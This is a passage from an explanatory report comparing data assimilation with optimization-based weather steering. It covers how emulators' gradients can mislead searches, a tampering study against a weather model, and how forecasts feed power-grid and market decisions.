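Hoffman and his colleagues adapted 4D-Var to steer simulated hurricanes. They kept most of the method but replaced its observations with an estimate of property damage. 4D-Var has an epistemic objective, which a system meets by improving an estimate or forecast, while steering has an interventional objective, which a system meets by changing the world. If one formula can serve both, the difference must lie in what its terms represent and how people use the answer.

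### One equation, two readings

With a background of 1 for today and a value of 3 for tomorrow, the one-number model's cost function was

$$J(x) = \tfrac{1}{2}(x-1)^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}(2x-3)^2$$

The objective is smallest at $x = 1.4$, which is 0.4 above the starting value. If the 3 is a thermometer reading, today's anomaly was probably closer to 1.4 than to 1, and the 0.4 corrects the estimate of it. If the 3 is the anomaly somebody wants tomorrow, today's anomaly is 1, and they would have to warm the air by 0.4.

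| In the formula | When estimating | When steering |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Background, the best guess before the reading | Present state of the air |
| 3 | Observation | Target |
| Weight on $(x-1)^2$ | Set by the background's typical error | Cost of pushing the air |
| Weight on $(2x-3)^2$ | Set by the thermometer's typical error | How much missing the target matters |
| 0.4 | Analysis increment, a correction to the estimate | Action, a push on the air |

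Sawada (2024), in *Ensemble Kalman filter meets model predictive control in chaotic systems*, makes the same comparison for full-sized systems. In model predictive control, engineers use a model to plan a short series of actions, carry out the first of them and then plan again. A typical cost function is

$$J(u) = \sum_t u_t^T C_u^{-1} u_t + \sum_t \big(r_t - H(x_t)\big)^T C_r^{-1}\big(r_t - H(x_t)\big)$$

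Here $u_t$ is the push at time $t$, $r_t$ is the desired state, and $H$ picks out the quantities the target concerns. The matrices $C_u$ and $C_r$ set the penalties for pushing and for missing the target. If the only push comes at the start, the objective has the same form as the 4D-Var cost function, with $u_0$ in place of the difference between the starting state and the background.

The weights are harder to carry over. Sawada sets $C_u$ equal to the uncertainty of the current estimate, so that existing Kalman filter software can calculate the push. Suppose a better instrument cuts the background's error variance in the one-number model from 1 to 0.25. The correction then shrinks from 0.4 to 0.25, as it should, because the background is more accurate. But the planned push shrinks by the same amount, and tomorrow's forecast falls from 2.8 to 2.5, even though warming the air takes as much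 energy as before.

A user can compensate by giving the target more weight. Sawada tested the method on the Lorenz system, whose path switches unpredictably between two wing-shaped regions. When the weight on the target was heavy enough, small pushes kept the system in one region through 16,000 cycles of estimation and control.

Plausible errors in an analysis of the real atmosphere can be far larger than the changes people could practically make to it. An analysis can easily be wrong by 1°C. The air above each square metre of ground has a mass of about 10 tonnes, and warming a kilogram of it by 1°C takes about 1,000 joules. Warming a column 1,000 km on a side by that much would take roughly $10^{19}$ joules, or between three and four years' output from all US nuclear power plants.

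The cyclone experiment by Sawada and colleagues pursued both kinds of objective every hour. The program first corrected its estimate of the storm from measurements, then used the target pressure to calculate an intervention. Before applying the intervention, it removed any changes that would have added moisture, which the team considered technologically unrealistic. This rule is unnecessary when estimating the storm, because the real air may well be moister than the background forecast.

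### How far the duality goes

Engineers have known about this connection since Rudolf Kalman's work on filtering around 1960. Kalman and Bucy (1961) call it the Duality Principle, a link between the theory of filtering and the theory of control. For a single number, the two halves are

$$\frac{d\Sigma}{dt} = c + 2a\Sigma - s\Sigma^2, \qquad -\frac{dV}{dt} = q + 2aV - eV^2$$

The left equation describes a filter that estimates an anomaly. $\Sigma$ is the variance of its error, $a$ is the rate at which anomalies grow, $c$ is the strength of random disturbances, and $s$ is the precision of the thermometer. The right equation describes a controller that pushes the anomaly toward zero. An anomaly of $x$ leads to a future penalty of $\tfrac{1}{2}Vx^2$, $q$ sets how heavily anomalies are penalized, and $e$ is the heater's effect relative to the penalty for using it. A precise thermometer therefore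 has the same role in the left equation as a powerful heater with a low penalty has in the right one.

With $a = 1$, $c = q = 3$ and $s = e = 1$, both $\Sigma$ and $V$ settle at 3. The filter then corrects its estimate at three times the gap between the reading and the estimate, and the controller pushes at three times the anomaly. The minus sign on the right reverses time, so the controller has to work backward from future penalties, whereas the filter's uncertainty builds up from the past.

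This version needs a linear system, quadratic costs and noise that follows a bell curve. *General duality between optimal control and estimation* (Todorov, 2008) extends the duality to nonlinear systems by treating costs as negative logarithms of probabilities, so a state that is ten times less probable has a cost about 2.3 units higher. Suppose a controller incurs such a cost for each mismatch with the readings and for each push, with the cost of a push set by how unlikely the system was to make the same jump by itself. Todorov proves that the controller's lowest-cost path is then the most probable path given the readings.

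Todorov's results give the usual estimation problems a control counterpart, but they give only a special class of control problems an estimation counterpart. In the continuous case, pushes must act in the same directions as the random disturbances and be penalized less where those disturbances are stronger. Todorov conjectures that control problems outside this class may have no estimation counterpart. Steering a storm seems to fall outside it, because natural disturbances occur everywhere but an aircraft can reach only a few clouds.

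A method that computes a correction as if for an estimate, and then deletes whatever no device could do, can therefore miss its target. In the earlier example of rainfall that changes by $3a + b$, the smallest change that reaches a target of 3 was $a = 0.9$ and $b = 0.3$. If no device can reach the second place, deleting $b$ leaves a rainfall change of only 2.7. Solving the problem again with the restriction gives $a = 1$ and reaches the target. Sawada and colleagues made deletions of this kind, so their push may also have been less effective than the best permitted one.

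Researchers also borrow ideas from control for data assimilation. *Learning to Assimilate* (Srivastava, Marouf Sofian and colleagues, 2025) treats assimilation as a control problem. It trains a small neural network controller to nudge the internal steps of a frozen forecasting model towards upcoming observations, with a penalty for departing from the model's usual behaviour. Training uses gradients, but the finished controller needs no new search for each forecast. Applied to GenCast, a Google DeepMind emulator that generates many possible forecasts, the controller reduced temperature errors 12 to 48 hours ahead when observations were sparse. Although the paper often uses the language of control and steering, its controller acts only on numbers inside the model, and its objective is about knowing the weather.

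### Typhoon Jebi

Nakano, Nasuno and Kodama (2026), from the Japan Agency for Marine-Earth Science and Technology (JAMSTEC), used Typhoon Jebi, which struck western Japan in September 2018, to test steering in NeuralGCM. In *Control simulation experiments using a differentiable global climate model*, they describe steering a model towards a desired target as "mathematically analogous to data assimilation".

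The search used gradients to adjust the starting temperatures in the troposphere, the lowest layer of the atmosphere. Its objective was to reduce the mismatch between the forecast and a target map of 500-hPa height, over a box covering much of Japan and the ocean to its south and east. The forecast moved towards the target. The abstract gives no figures for the size of the temperature changes or the movement of the typhoon, so the result shows that the search works in this kind of model but provides little evidence of how hard Jebi would have been to move.

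The same calculation can serve either objective, depending on where the target map comes from. It would be a search for a better starting state if the map came from the weather record, as in Vonich and Hakim's work on the heatwave, and a steering experiment if somebody drew the map to put Typhoon Jebi out at sea. Even the steering experiment would change only the inputs to a forecast. Sawada and colleagues applied their pushes to a separate simulation, which comes closer to acting on a world outside the model.

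### What the formula leaves out

Philosophers use the term "direction of fit" for the difference between a belief, which should match the world, and a desire, which the world should come to match. In 1957 Elizabeth Anscombe gave the example of a man who shops from a list while a detective writes down what he buys. The two lists could be identical, but if both have butter and the man has put margarine in his basket, the detective should correct his list, while the shopper should swap the margarine for butter.

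In the one-number model, the answer of 1.4 gives a forecast of 2.8, which is 0.2 below 3. A forecaster who read the 3 off a thermometer would attribute the gap to errors in the thermometer, the background or the model. For someone who chose 3 as a target, the gap only means that the air will be slightly colder than they wanted, and they can either make a larger change or accept it.

Changing the weather requires a device that can act on the atmosphere. A forecasting centre can carry out the result of an assimilation by writing 1.4 into the file that starts the next forecast, but carrying out the steering result requires a heater. Without one, the 0.4 is only the answer to a hypothetical question. Some searches do assume a particular device. The *Progress Report* from JST, the agency that funds Japan's weather-control programme, describes a search for places where cloud seeding from aircraft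 and ships would weaken a cyclone. The best places included certain regions outside the ring of cloud around the eye, and the effect came two to three days later.

The formula also doesn't include who is harmed by a mistake. A bad analysis can hurt people if it leads to a missed hurricane warning, but it leaves the storm unchanged, and new readings that can correct it arrive within hours. If a push to the atmosphere is a mistake, it changes the weather for people who may have had no part in the decision, and the next cycle can't undo it.

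This matters even when the search does exactly what its designers asked. *Optimizing Geoengineering Interventions Using Differentiable Climate Models* (Dubey, Abbot and Chattopadhyay, 2026) simulated a planet whose oceans had warmed by 4°C and searched for a pattern of ocean cooling that would return land temperatures to normal. It used gradients through JAX-GCM, a physics-based model. The optimizer set the cooling strength in five latitude bands. It worked eight days at a time because gradients became unreliable beyond about two weeks.

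One version of the objective scored only the average land temperature. It removed most of the warming on land by concentrating the cooling near the equator, which dried the tropics. Rainfall there went from too high on the warmed planet to too low by a similar amount. Another version also scored the pattern of temperature across the land. It removed about 92% of the warming with roughly 10% more cooling effort, and its error in equatorial rainfall was almost ten times smaller. Neither version scored rainfall. In data assimilation, a rain gauge can later reveal an error in a quantity that the objective left out, but in a real cooling programme it would do so only after the drought had happened.

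### Seeing and doing

Steering the weather also requires interventional predictions, which give the probable weather tomorrow if somebody makes today's air warm, or $p(y \mid \mathrm{do}(x))$. A conditional prediction, $p(y \mid x)$, gives the probable weather tomorrow if today's air turns out to be warm. The two usually differ when a hidden factor affects both $x$ and $y$, as *Causal World Models by Unsupervised Deconfounding of Physical Dynamics* (2020) explains.

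Dry soil is such a factor, because it heats the air today and will still be dry tomorrow. Suppose today's temperature anomaly always equals the dryness of the soil, $D$, and tomorrow's anomaly is half of today's plus $1.5D$. In the archive, tomorrow's anomaly is then always twice today's. An emulator that takes in only temperature can learn this factor of 2 and make perfect forecasts. But if a heater warms today's air by 0.4, the emulator's forecast for tomorrow will rise by 0.8, while the actual temperature tomorrow will rise by only 0.2, because the soil is no drier than before.

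The same emulator would work well for data assimilation. A warm reading tomorrow is evidence that the soil is dry and that today's air is warm, even though today's warm air isn't the main cause of tomorrow's warmth. An emulator can therefore be accurate enough to recover the state of the atmosphere and still be wrong by a factor of four about the effect of a push. *Causally Correct Partial Models for Reinforcement Learning* (2020) finds a related problem in AI agents that plan with a model of only part of their surroundings. Such models often make wrong predictions once the agent changes how it acts.

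A complete description of the atmosphere would remove this source of error. Air at a given temperature, pressure and humidity behaves the same way whether the sun or a heater warmed it, so the next state depends on the present state and outside influences such as sunlight. GraphCast's variables come much closer to a complete description than a single thermometer reading does, but they omit soil moisture and sea temperature.

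Adding the missing variable may not be enough. In the example, the rules $2x$, $2D$ and $0.5x + 1.5D$ for tomorrow's anomaly would all fit the archive equally well, because $x$ and $D$ are always equal. To tell these rules apart, the emulator must train on days when warm air lay over moist soil. Real weather provides many such days, since winds carry warm air in from elsewhere. A change of a degree or two may therefore resemble something in the archive. The sudden warming of 21°C in the Aurora experiment on Hurricane Sandy almost certainly does not, so accurate forecasts of ordinary days are little evidence that the emulator's response to it is right.

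Emulators have done well in some tests of unusual changes. Hakim and Masanam (2023), in *Dynamical Tests of a Deep-Learning Weather Prediction Model*, added a steady source of heat in the tropics to Pangu-Weather, starting from averaged conditions unlike its training data. The emulator produced the wind and pressure pattern that theory predicts near such heating, and waves that spread towards higher latitudes. They suggest using emulators to test ideas quickly before running a computationally demanding physics-based model. This is better evidence about interventions than a high forecast score, though a realistic pattern doesn't guarantee that a storm would move by the right distance. GraphCast failed an apparently easier test, the correction based on a single pressure reading.

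Dubey and colleagues also tested their cooling plan in NeuralGCM and in LUCIE, a learned climate emulator, and it worked in both without further optimization. This makes it less likely that the plan depended on a quirk of JAX-GCM. However, JAX-GCM uses NeuralGCM's dynamical core, and 4°C of warming is a large departure from past climate for any learned model.

Changing a model's input does not always represent a possible intervention. *AtmoRep* (2023) describes a learned model that takes in the date as well as the weather. When its developers combined weather from recent years with dates from an earlier period, the model's output shifted towards the climate of that period, though by less than the real difference. The paper presents this as a counterfactual "within the learned distribution". But the date only stands in for things that changed over the years, such as greenhouse gas levels,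 so changing it would not affect the real atmosphere.

Other researchers try to learn which variables affect which. *Causal Climate Emulation with Bayesian Filtering* (2025) introduces an emulator with an explicit causal graph. In one experiment, strengthening an El Niño, a warming of the tropical Pacific, in one simulated month led the model to forecast higher temperatures around the world for the next. The graph makes the assumed causes easier to inspect, but errors in it can make the predicted effects wrong.

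*When Do Causal World Models Help Modular LLM Agents* (2026) describes how predictions go wrong when hidden factors influence both the choice of an action and its outcome. Weather archives have an advantage here, because almost nobody has deliberately altered the weather they record, so this kind of bias is rare. It could appear if storm steering became routine, since operators would intervene mostly in the storms that looked most dangerous. An emulator trained on the results might then associate intervention with severe damage.

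### Where the labels blur

Two facts classify most of the searches in the earlier sections, namely what the objective scores and what carries out the result.

| Case | What the objective scores | What carries out the result | Kind of objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4D-Var | Fit to the background and to readings already taken | A file that starts the next forecast | Epistemic |
| Targeted observation | Accuracy of a later forecast | A research aircraft | Epistemic |
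| Hurricane Fiona search | Closeness of a forecast to an invented storm | Nothing | Epistemic in its use |
| Steering studies | A simulated storm's damage, pressure or position | A simulated push | Interventional, but only inside a simulation |
| Steering a real storm | A real storm's damage or position | A device that does not yet exist | Interventional |

Hoffman, Henderson and Nehrkorn (2011), in *Potential of 4d-VAR for exigent forecasting of severe weather*, propose a search that is harder to classify. It adds a damage term to 4D-Var to find the worst outcome that is still consistent with what forecasters know:

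$$J = J_b + J_o + w_d J_d$$

$J_b$ and $J_o$ measure the distance from the background and the observations, and $J_d$ is defined so that more damage lowers the total. As the weight $w_d$ increases, the search finds worse and less probable outcomes. Forecasters would stop when the result became unrealistic, and could use the final value of $J_b$ to help judge how likely it was. For instance, if a small change to the starting state would allow tornadoes, forecasters should take the risk seriously even if the ordinary forecast has none.

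Hoffman and colleagues use their earlier work on Hurricane Andrew as a prototype for this method, with the sign of the damage term reversed. They call the result a "best case scenario". A forecaster could use that search to check whether Andrew might weaken on its own, given measurement errors, and an operator could use it to decide where to heat the air. As with the Fiona search, only the use of the result would distinguish a project about knowing the weather from one about changing it.

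A powerful actuator can also blur the distinction, even when the system's use is clear. Suppose a system is scored only on the accuracy of its three-day storm forecasts and can choose between aircraft that drop instruments and aircraft that steer the storm. Better measurements might reduce the typical error from 200 km to 150 km, while holding the storm on a steadier path might reduce it to 100 km. The system would then meet an epistemic objective by changing the weather. Something similar happened in Sawada's controlled Lorenz system, which settled into a repeating orbit that is far easier to predict than its usual chaotic one. Today's research flights avoid this problem because their instruments are far too small to affect a storm.

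## What happens when the optimizer exploits the model's errors?

An optimizer can also score well without improving an estimate or changing the weather. If the model is wrong about some input in a way that improves the score, the search may end at that input, and the result will reflect the model's error. This model exploitation can happen even when the model forecasts very accurately.

### Small errors, wrong slopes

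Suppose tomorrow's temperature anomaly is always exactly $2x$, and an emulator forecasts

$$y = 2x + 0.01\sin(1000x)$$

The forecast is never wrong by more than 0.01 degrees. But its gradient is $2 + 10\cos(1000x)$, which swings between $-8$ and 12, while the correct value is always 2. At many points the gradient has the wrong sign, and a search that takes small enough steps will get stuck on the first ripple. Training does little to smooth the ripples because it penalizes only forecast errors, and the ripples add at most 0.0001 to the squared error.

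Chen, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity Fidelity Reveals Physical Dependencies Beyond Forecast Accuracy in Deep-Learning Earth-System Models*, looked for this problem in a simple system, a fluid heated from below. They trained four emulators on the same simulations. For one forecast result, the average temperature of a small region 20 steps ahead, they compared the emulators' gradients with those from the simulation's own adjoint.

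| Emulator | Rank by forecast accuracy | Similarity to the adjoint's map (1 = same pattern) | Error relative to the adjoint's map |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFactFormer-RB | 1 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Swin Transformer | 2 | 0.3 | about 2 |
| AFNO | 3 | 0.5 | 1.4 |
| FNO | 4 | 0.3 | about 2 |

All four emulators forecast well, with errors below about 12% even after 100 steps. But three of them did worse in the last column than a blank map showing no sensitivity anywhere, which would score 1. The second-best forecaster's gradients were no better than the worst forecaster's. Each emulator's gradients correctly predicted how its own forecast would respond to a small change, so the gradient errors came from what the emulators had learned, not from the differentiation.

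### One false peak

A search also chooses where to use the model. Suppose somebody wants to find the change to today's temperature that would bring the most rain tomorrow:

| Change in temperature | 0°C | 1°C | 2°C | 3°C | 4°C | 5°C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual rainfall (mm) | 6 | 9 | 10 | 9 | 6 | 1 |
| Emulator's forecast (mm) | 6 | 9 | 10 | 9 | 6 | 12 |

The emulator is wrong only at 5°C. If one test day in 1,000 resembles that case, the emulator's root-mean-square test error is about 0.35 mm. But a search for the most rain among all six options always picks 5°C, where the emulator forecasts 12 mm but only 1 mm would fall. If the emulator had forecast 0 mm there, the error would have been harmless, because the search would not have picked 5°C.

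A gradient-based search that starts at 0°C and takes small steps would climb to 2°C and stop, so a weaker search can give a better answer than a thorough one. A search can also exploit the emulator's errors when there is no large false peak. Suppose ten plans are equally good and the emulator's errors in scoring them follow a bell curve with a typical size of 1. On average, the plan that scores best will be overrated by about 1.5, or by about 3.2 if there are 1,000 plans, even though the emulator is unbiased over all of them.

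### GraphCast and NeuralGCM against a physics model

In *Exploring the Use of Machine Learning Weather Models in Data Assimilation*, Tian, Holdaway and Kleist, of the US weather agency NOAA, checked the gradients of two weather emulators against those of MPAS-A, a physics-based model. They first tested the tangent linear calculation, which carries a small change forward through the forecast, whereas the adjoint carries a gradient backward. Starting from the ERA5 state of 1 January 2022, they changed only the west-east wind at one point in the core of a jet stream and computed the effect on the forecast six hours ahead.

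GraphCast and MPAS-A both produced a response downstream, like the large waves that travel along real jet streams, although the two responses differed in strength and distance. GraphCast also kept a strong response at the original point, extending up and down through the atmosphere, while MPAS-A had none there. In a jet of 50 metres per second, air travels more than 1,000 km in six hours, so a disturbance should not stay where it began.

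The team then used the adjoints to find what affected the temperature at that point six hours later. GraphCast's sensitivity to wind lay upstream and resembled MPAS-A's in pattern and size, but it was noisy at many heights. Its sensitivity to humidity was about ten times stronger than MPAS-A's. GraphCast was sensitive to temperature only at the point itself, while MPAS-A showed a wave pattern upstream. NeuralGCM's sensitivity maps had sensible upstream patterns, which Tian and colleagues link to its physics solver. The maps also had noise at various heights, especially for temperature, probably from the neural network.

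GraphCast's adjoint matched its tangent linear calculation to 15 digits, so a programming mistake is an unlikely explanation. The benchmark, MPAS-A's adjoint, covers the large-scale flow but leaves out clouds, convection and radiation, which could account for some of the difference in humidity. The missing upstream temperature signal is harder to explain this way, because MPAS-A's adjoint includes the flow that carries heat downstream. However, the detailed results are for only one place and one date.

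### Why such gradients can still be useful

Penny (2026), in *Data Assimilation in the era of the AI revolution*, argues that the fault is fundamental to emulators trained on squared error. Squared error encourages blurring, which removes the small disturbances whose growth makes weather chaotic. Suppose a difference too small to observe decides whether tomorrow's anomaly is 10 or $-10$. The best forecast by squared error is 0 either way, so the emulator's gradient for that difference is also 0, even though the difference changes the real anomaly by 20. Penny expects searches that use such gradients to get trapped in meaningless solutions, and considers hybrids such as NeuralGCM more suitable.

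The three-month reconstruction from barometer readings fits this view, since it used NeuralGCM. But GraphCast's gradients have produced results that hold up elsewhere. The heatwave correction by Vonich and Hakim (2024) also worked in Pangu-Weather, and Doyle and Lloveras report broad agreement with physics adjoints. For the cyclone Xynthia, Baño-Medina and colleagues compared effects as well as maps, and found that changes built from the emulator's gradients had effects similar to those built from the physics adjoint.

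These findings are compatible with the tests by Tian and colleagues, partly because the studies measured different things. Tian and colleagues looked at the temperature at a single point after six hours, which is one step of GraphCast, while the Xynthia study looked at the energy of the winds over a whole bay after 36 hours. The gradient of an average is the average of the gradients, so unrelated errors at different points partly cancel. Averaging over 100 points shrinks them by a factor of ten.

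The uses also differ in how much noise they tolerate. Flight planning only requires identifying which region matters, so a roughly correct map is enough. A 4D-Var search adds the whole pattern, including its noise, to the starting state. Tian and colleagues warn that a correction based on one reading could then fit that reading better but make the forecast worse elsewhere.

Some claims about these gradients are still hard to check. Doyle and Lloveras consider GraphCast's gradients valid for about ten days or more, but physics adjoints don't work over such long periods, so there is no direct benchmark. *Forecast error diagnostics in neural weather models* provides a partial substitute by replacing the tropical weather in an emulator's forecasts with ERA5 data. This hardly improved the forecasts for the middle latitudes, and the gradients had also shown almost no influence from the tropics.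 That agreement supports the gradients as a description of the emulator, but the emulator itself could be wrong about the tropics.

### Does the rest of the weather follow?

Researchers can also look for such errors without gradients. In the real atmosphere, temperature shapes the pressure pattern, and pressure drives the wind, so a model that receives correct temperatures should gradually correct its winds. Diggikar, Halem and Raman (2026), in *An AI-Based OSSE Framework to Evaluate Learned Physical Consistency*, tested this in four emulators. They let each one run freely for 30 days, until its forecast had drifted far from the real weather. For the next 30 days, they replaced its temperatures with reanalysis values every six hours. In other runs, they replaced the winds instead.

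Averaged over the temperature and wind experiments, errors in the variables that were not overwritten fell by 52.2% in Prithvi WxC, 46.2% in Aurora, 42.6% in FourCastNet V2 and 20.5% in GraphCast. In the first three models, correct winds improved temperatures more than correct temperatures improved winds.

GraphCast did worst when Diggikar and colleagues overwrote temperatures at all 37 levels. By day 60, its winds near the South Pole had reached about 1,895 metres per second, more than five times the speed of sound. Leaving the top 11 levels alone prevented this, but the height of the 500-hPa surface still got worse at three of the four latitudes they examined. They have not established the cause, but GraphCast's training gave almost no weight to errors high in the stratosphere, which may have contributed.

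These runs all began on the same date, and forecasting centres don't overwrite a model's state so abruptly. But accurate temperatures were enough to make GraphCast produce impossible weather, even without an optimizer searching for errors. An optimizer free to change the upper atmosphere could reach similar states if they improved its score.

### Errors that somebody looks for on purpose

*Adversarial Observations in Weather Forecasting* (Imgrund, Eisenhofer and Rieck, 2025) studied whether someone could mislead forecasters by tampering with measurements. In simulations with GenCast, changing about 0.1% of the measurements, comparable to tampering with data from one satellite, could make the model forecast an extreme event that was not coming or miss one that was. Even under ideal conditions, detection succeeded less than 3.1% of the time.

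Some of this sensitivity may come from the atmosphere rather than from GenCast, since small changes also moved typhoons in the physics-based model WRF. The experiment altered GenCast's gridded input, so it doesn't show how much of the tampering would survive data assimilation, where readings from other instruments would partly offset it.

No weather emulator is yet provably resistant to such changes, so Imgrund and colleagues recommend delaying large-scale use of AI forecasts unless forecasters can fully trust their data sources. Forecasting centres have not waited, but those that also run a physics-based model can at least investigate when the two forecasts disagree sharply.

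### Comparing the remedies

The simplest protection is to limit the size of the change. In the rainfall example, a limit of 3°C excludes the false peak, and the search finds the real one. This works when the model's errors lie far from ordinary weather. It would not help with a false peak at 1°C, and the GenCast result suggests that harmful changes can be very small. A plain limit also treats a realistic pattern the same as random noise of equal size. The background term in 4D-Var is more selective, because it penalizes a change more heavily if real forecast errors rarely look like it.

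Noise penalties limit fine detail that fades too quickly for the rest of the objective to constrain. In their study of GraphCast and Pangu-Weather, Vonich and Hakim added a penalty based on the difference between each grid point and its four neighbours. If one point is 1°C warmer than everything around it, the sum of the squared differences rises by 20, while warming the whole map by 1°C adds nothing. Such a penalty can't catch smooth, widespread errors, and a strong one might also erase real detail, such as the core of a hurricane.

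Rerunning the result in another model can catch smooth mistakes too. Fiona's landfall persisted in such a rerun, though only in finer versions of the same model, while the results of the 30-day searches did less well in Pangu-Weather. The second model can also check proposed changes during the search, as Pangu-Weather did for Vonich and Hakim. In the first stage of that experiment, 17% of the proposed changes to the starting state improved both models' forecasts, while 45% helped only GraphCast. Without this check, a long search can eventually make Pangu-Weather's forecasts worse while GraphCast's keep improving, which is a sign that the search should have stopped earlier.

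Once the search uses a second model to accept or reject candidates, that model is no longer an independent check on the result. A third model, preferably one based on physics, would then have to check it.

Checking by eye is a weak substitute. The winds in AI-generated storms can look convincing but violate gradient wind balance, especially near the centre, according to Rice University's *AI weather models show promise for hurricane forecasts*. Gradient wind balance is the relationship between pressure and circling winds in a mature cyclone.

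Developers could also train models to have better gradients from the start. *When Does Jacobian Fine-Tuning Stabilize Neural PDE Emulators?* (2026) describes training an emulator to match a physics solver's derivatives along the direction of the emulator's own accumulated error. This is meant to keep long forecasts stable, and it may also suit searches. But in small models whose errors already grew at about the right rate, it improved at most one of 17 training runs. It also needs a solver to supply the derivatives, because an archive such as ERA5 records only the weather that occurred.

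Observations held out of the search are the strongest test because they come from the atmosphere and not from a model. Fitting the readings that the search did use is not enough. When Slivinski and colleagues filtered the noise out of GraphCast's corrections, its forecasts matched the barometer readings about as well as the physics-based model's did, even though its estimate of the air above the barometers was far worse. A comparison with balloon data would have exposed the problem. But held-out observations exist only for weather that happened.

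### Estimates meet the evidence sooner than plans

Suppose a false peak in an emulator causes 4D-Var to overestimate today's air temperature by 5°C. New observations can soon correct the mistake, and a forecasting centre with a 12-hour window gets about 730 such checks a year. If the same false peak leads somebody to plan a warming of 5°C to bring rain, people can use other models to look for problems with the plan, but they can't test the whole plan against observations until somebody warms the air.

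Even then, ordinary forecast errors can hide the effect of a single trial, and repeated trials reduce the uncertainty only slowly. Suppose an operator expects to move each hurricane by 100 km, and forecast errors scatter the results by about 270 km. The average over 30 storms would still be uncertain by about 50 km, and at one attempt a year, the trials would take 30 years.

The contrast has exceptions. An estimate can stay wrong for a long time where nobody measures, as it did above the barometers with the filtered version of GraphCast. Operators could also test some parts of a plan in advance, by trying a small push first or by checking whether the model correctly forecasts days when a similar change occurred naturally. Plans that people act on often are easier to check. A power company that uses weather forecasts to plan its market bids can compare its plan with the outcome every day,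 and each mistake does much less harm than a misdirected hurricane.

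## How do forecasts become decisions in power grids and energy markets?

Power companies act on weather forecasts every day. Grid operators have to keep supply and demand equal from moment to moment, and the weather affects both. Wind and sunshine change how much turbines and solar panels produce, and temperature changes how much electricity people use for heating and cooling. Many power plants need hours to start, so operators must decide which ones to run before they know how hard the wind will blow.

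### From wind speed to running plants

The process usually starts with an ensemble, a set of forecasts made from slightly different starting states or slightly different versions of the model. A program then converts the wind in each forecast into power. Raeth and Ludwig (2025) do this for European offshore wind farms in *Forecast Skill Is Not Decision Skill*. They multiply the wind speed at 10 metres by about 1.28 to estimate the speed at a turbine's hub, then apply a standard power curve. A turbine's power grows roughly with the cube of the wind speed between the speed at which it starts and the speed at which it reaches full output.

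Because wind power varies with the cube of wind speed, a wind speed forecast that is 10% too high gives a power forecast about 33% too high. Averaging the ensemble's wind speeds before converting them to power is also a mistake, because it underestimates the average power. If winds of 8 and 12 metres per second are equally likely, the average of their cubes is 1,120, but the cube of their average is 1,000.

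Demand forecasts work similarly. The forecasting company Amperon (2026) converts 51 ECMWF weather scenarios into a range of electricity demand forecasts for European countries.

The grid operator then uses software to decide which plants to start (unit commitment), how much each should produce (economic dispatch) and how much spare capacity to keep ready (reserves). The software searches for the cheapest plan within the limits of the plants and power lines. The plan depends heavily on the penalties set for wasted power and unmet demand. *Value-Oriented Forecast Combinations for Unit Commitment* (2025) sets them at $50 per megawatt-hour (MWh) of wasted wind power and $25,000 per MWh of unmet demand.

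Suppose the wind drops in one of 50 equally likely scenarios, leaving 100 MWh of demand unmet, and that starting another plant costs $20,000. If the penalty for unmet demand is $25,000 per MWh, the expected penalty for not starting the plant is $50,000, so the software starts it. At $5,000 per MWh, the expected penalty is $10,000, so the software leaves the plant off despite the risk of a blackout.

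This search usually needs no gradients through the weather model. It takes the forecast as a list of numbers, which could come from an emulator or a physics-based model. A gradient would show how changes to today's atmosphere could lower tomorrow's electricity costs, but a grid operator can't make those changes.

More detailed weather data can improve a grid's operating plan. Zhao and Yue (2026), in *A Joint Granular Forecasting and Optimization Framework for Weather-Aware Grid Operations*, simulated a distribution network representing New York City. With the same average weather for all three zones, the plan cut off 4.14 megawatts of demand. With separate weather for each zone, it cut off 1.76 megawatts, mainly because the solar forecast for one zone was more accurate. This is a single simulated case, so it is weak evidence of the typical benefit.

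Emulators may also help planners decide years ahead how much reserve a grid will need. Mathieu, Nayak and Kovoisto, in *Weather-Driven Large-Scale AI Forecast Time Series Simulation for Long-Term Planning*, use AIFS to simulate several decades of forecasts for Denmark and Germany. Comparing these forecasts with the simulated output shows how large the errors get and how often they affect many wind farms at once. Doing this with a physics-based model would take far more computation.

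### One forecast, two bids

A wind producer can sell its power a day ahead and settle any difference later. Suppose its forecast for one hour tomorrow gives ten equally likely outputs, from 10 to 100 MWh in steps of 10. Each MWh it promises but can't deliver costs it 30 euros. Each surplus MWh earns 10 euros less than it would have if sold in advance.

If the producer raises the bid from 20 to 30 MWh, the shortfall grows by 10 MWh in the two cases where output is 10 or 20 MWh, costing another 300 euros each. In the other eight cases, the surplus shrinks by 10 MWh, saving 100 euros each. Over the ten cases, the producer loses 600 euros and saves 800, so the higher bid is better. Going from 30 to 40 MWh would lose 900 euros and save only 700. The best bid is therefore 30 MWh, although the average output is 55 MWh.

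If the two costs are reversed, the best bid is 80 MWh:

| Bid | Average cost if a shortfall costs €30 and a surplus €10 per MWh | Average cost if a shortfall costs €10 and a surplus €30 per MWh |
|---|---|---|
| 30 MWh | €370 | €870 |
| 55 MWh | €500 | €500 |
| 80 MWh | €870 | €370 |

The forecast is the same in both columns. Only the objective has changed, and using the wrong one more than doubles the cost.

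In general, the best bid is the lowest output $b$ for which

$$P(\text{output} \le b) \;\ge\; \frac{c_{\text{surplus}}}{c_{\text{surplus}} + c_{\text{short}}}$$

The right-hand side is 0.25 in the first case and 0.75 in the second. According to *Wind Energy* (2013), Bremnes first gave this solution for wind power in 2004. This is a version of the newsvendor problem, in which a seller must decide how many newspapers to stock before knowing the demand.

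The rule assumes separate prices for shortfalls and surpluses. *Value-oriented forecast reconciliation for renewables in electricity markets* (2025) applies it to such a market, for a producer that is too small to move prices and indifferent to risk. *Day-Ahead Bidding Strategies for Wind Farm Operators under a One-Price Balancing Scheme* (2025) studies a market where one balancing price applies to everybody. With a day-ahead price $p_d$, a balancing price $p_b$ and an actual output $y$, the producer's income is

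$$p_d\,b + p_b\,(y - b) = p_b\,y + (p_d - p_b)\,b$$

If the producer expects the day-ahead price to be 2 euros higher than the balancing price, every extra MWh it promises earns 2 euros on average, regardless of the wind. A producer interested only in average income would promise as much as the rules allow. The paper uses the squared difference between the output and the bid to measure the risk of doing so. In the example with ten outputs, subtracting $0.1(y-b)^2$ from the income makes the best bid 65 MWh. Halving that penalty raises the bid to 75. The right penalty depends on how much risk the company wants to take, which the wind forecast can't show. *Risk Constrained Trading Strategies for Stochastic Generation with a Single-Price Balancing Market* (2017) lets the trader control risk more directly, by choosing the probability of ending up on the profitable side of the forecast.

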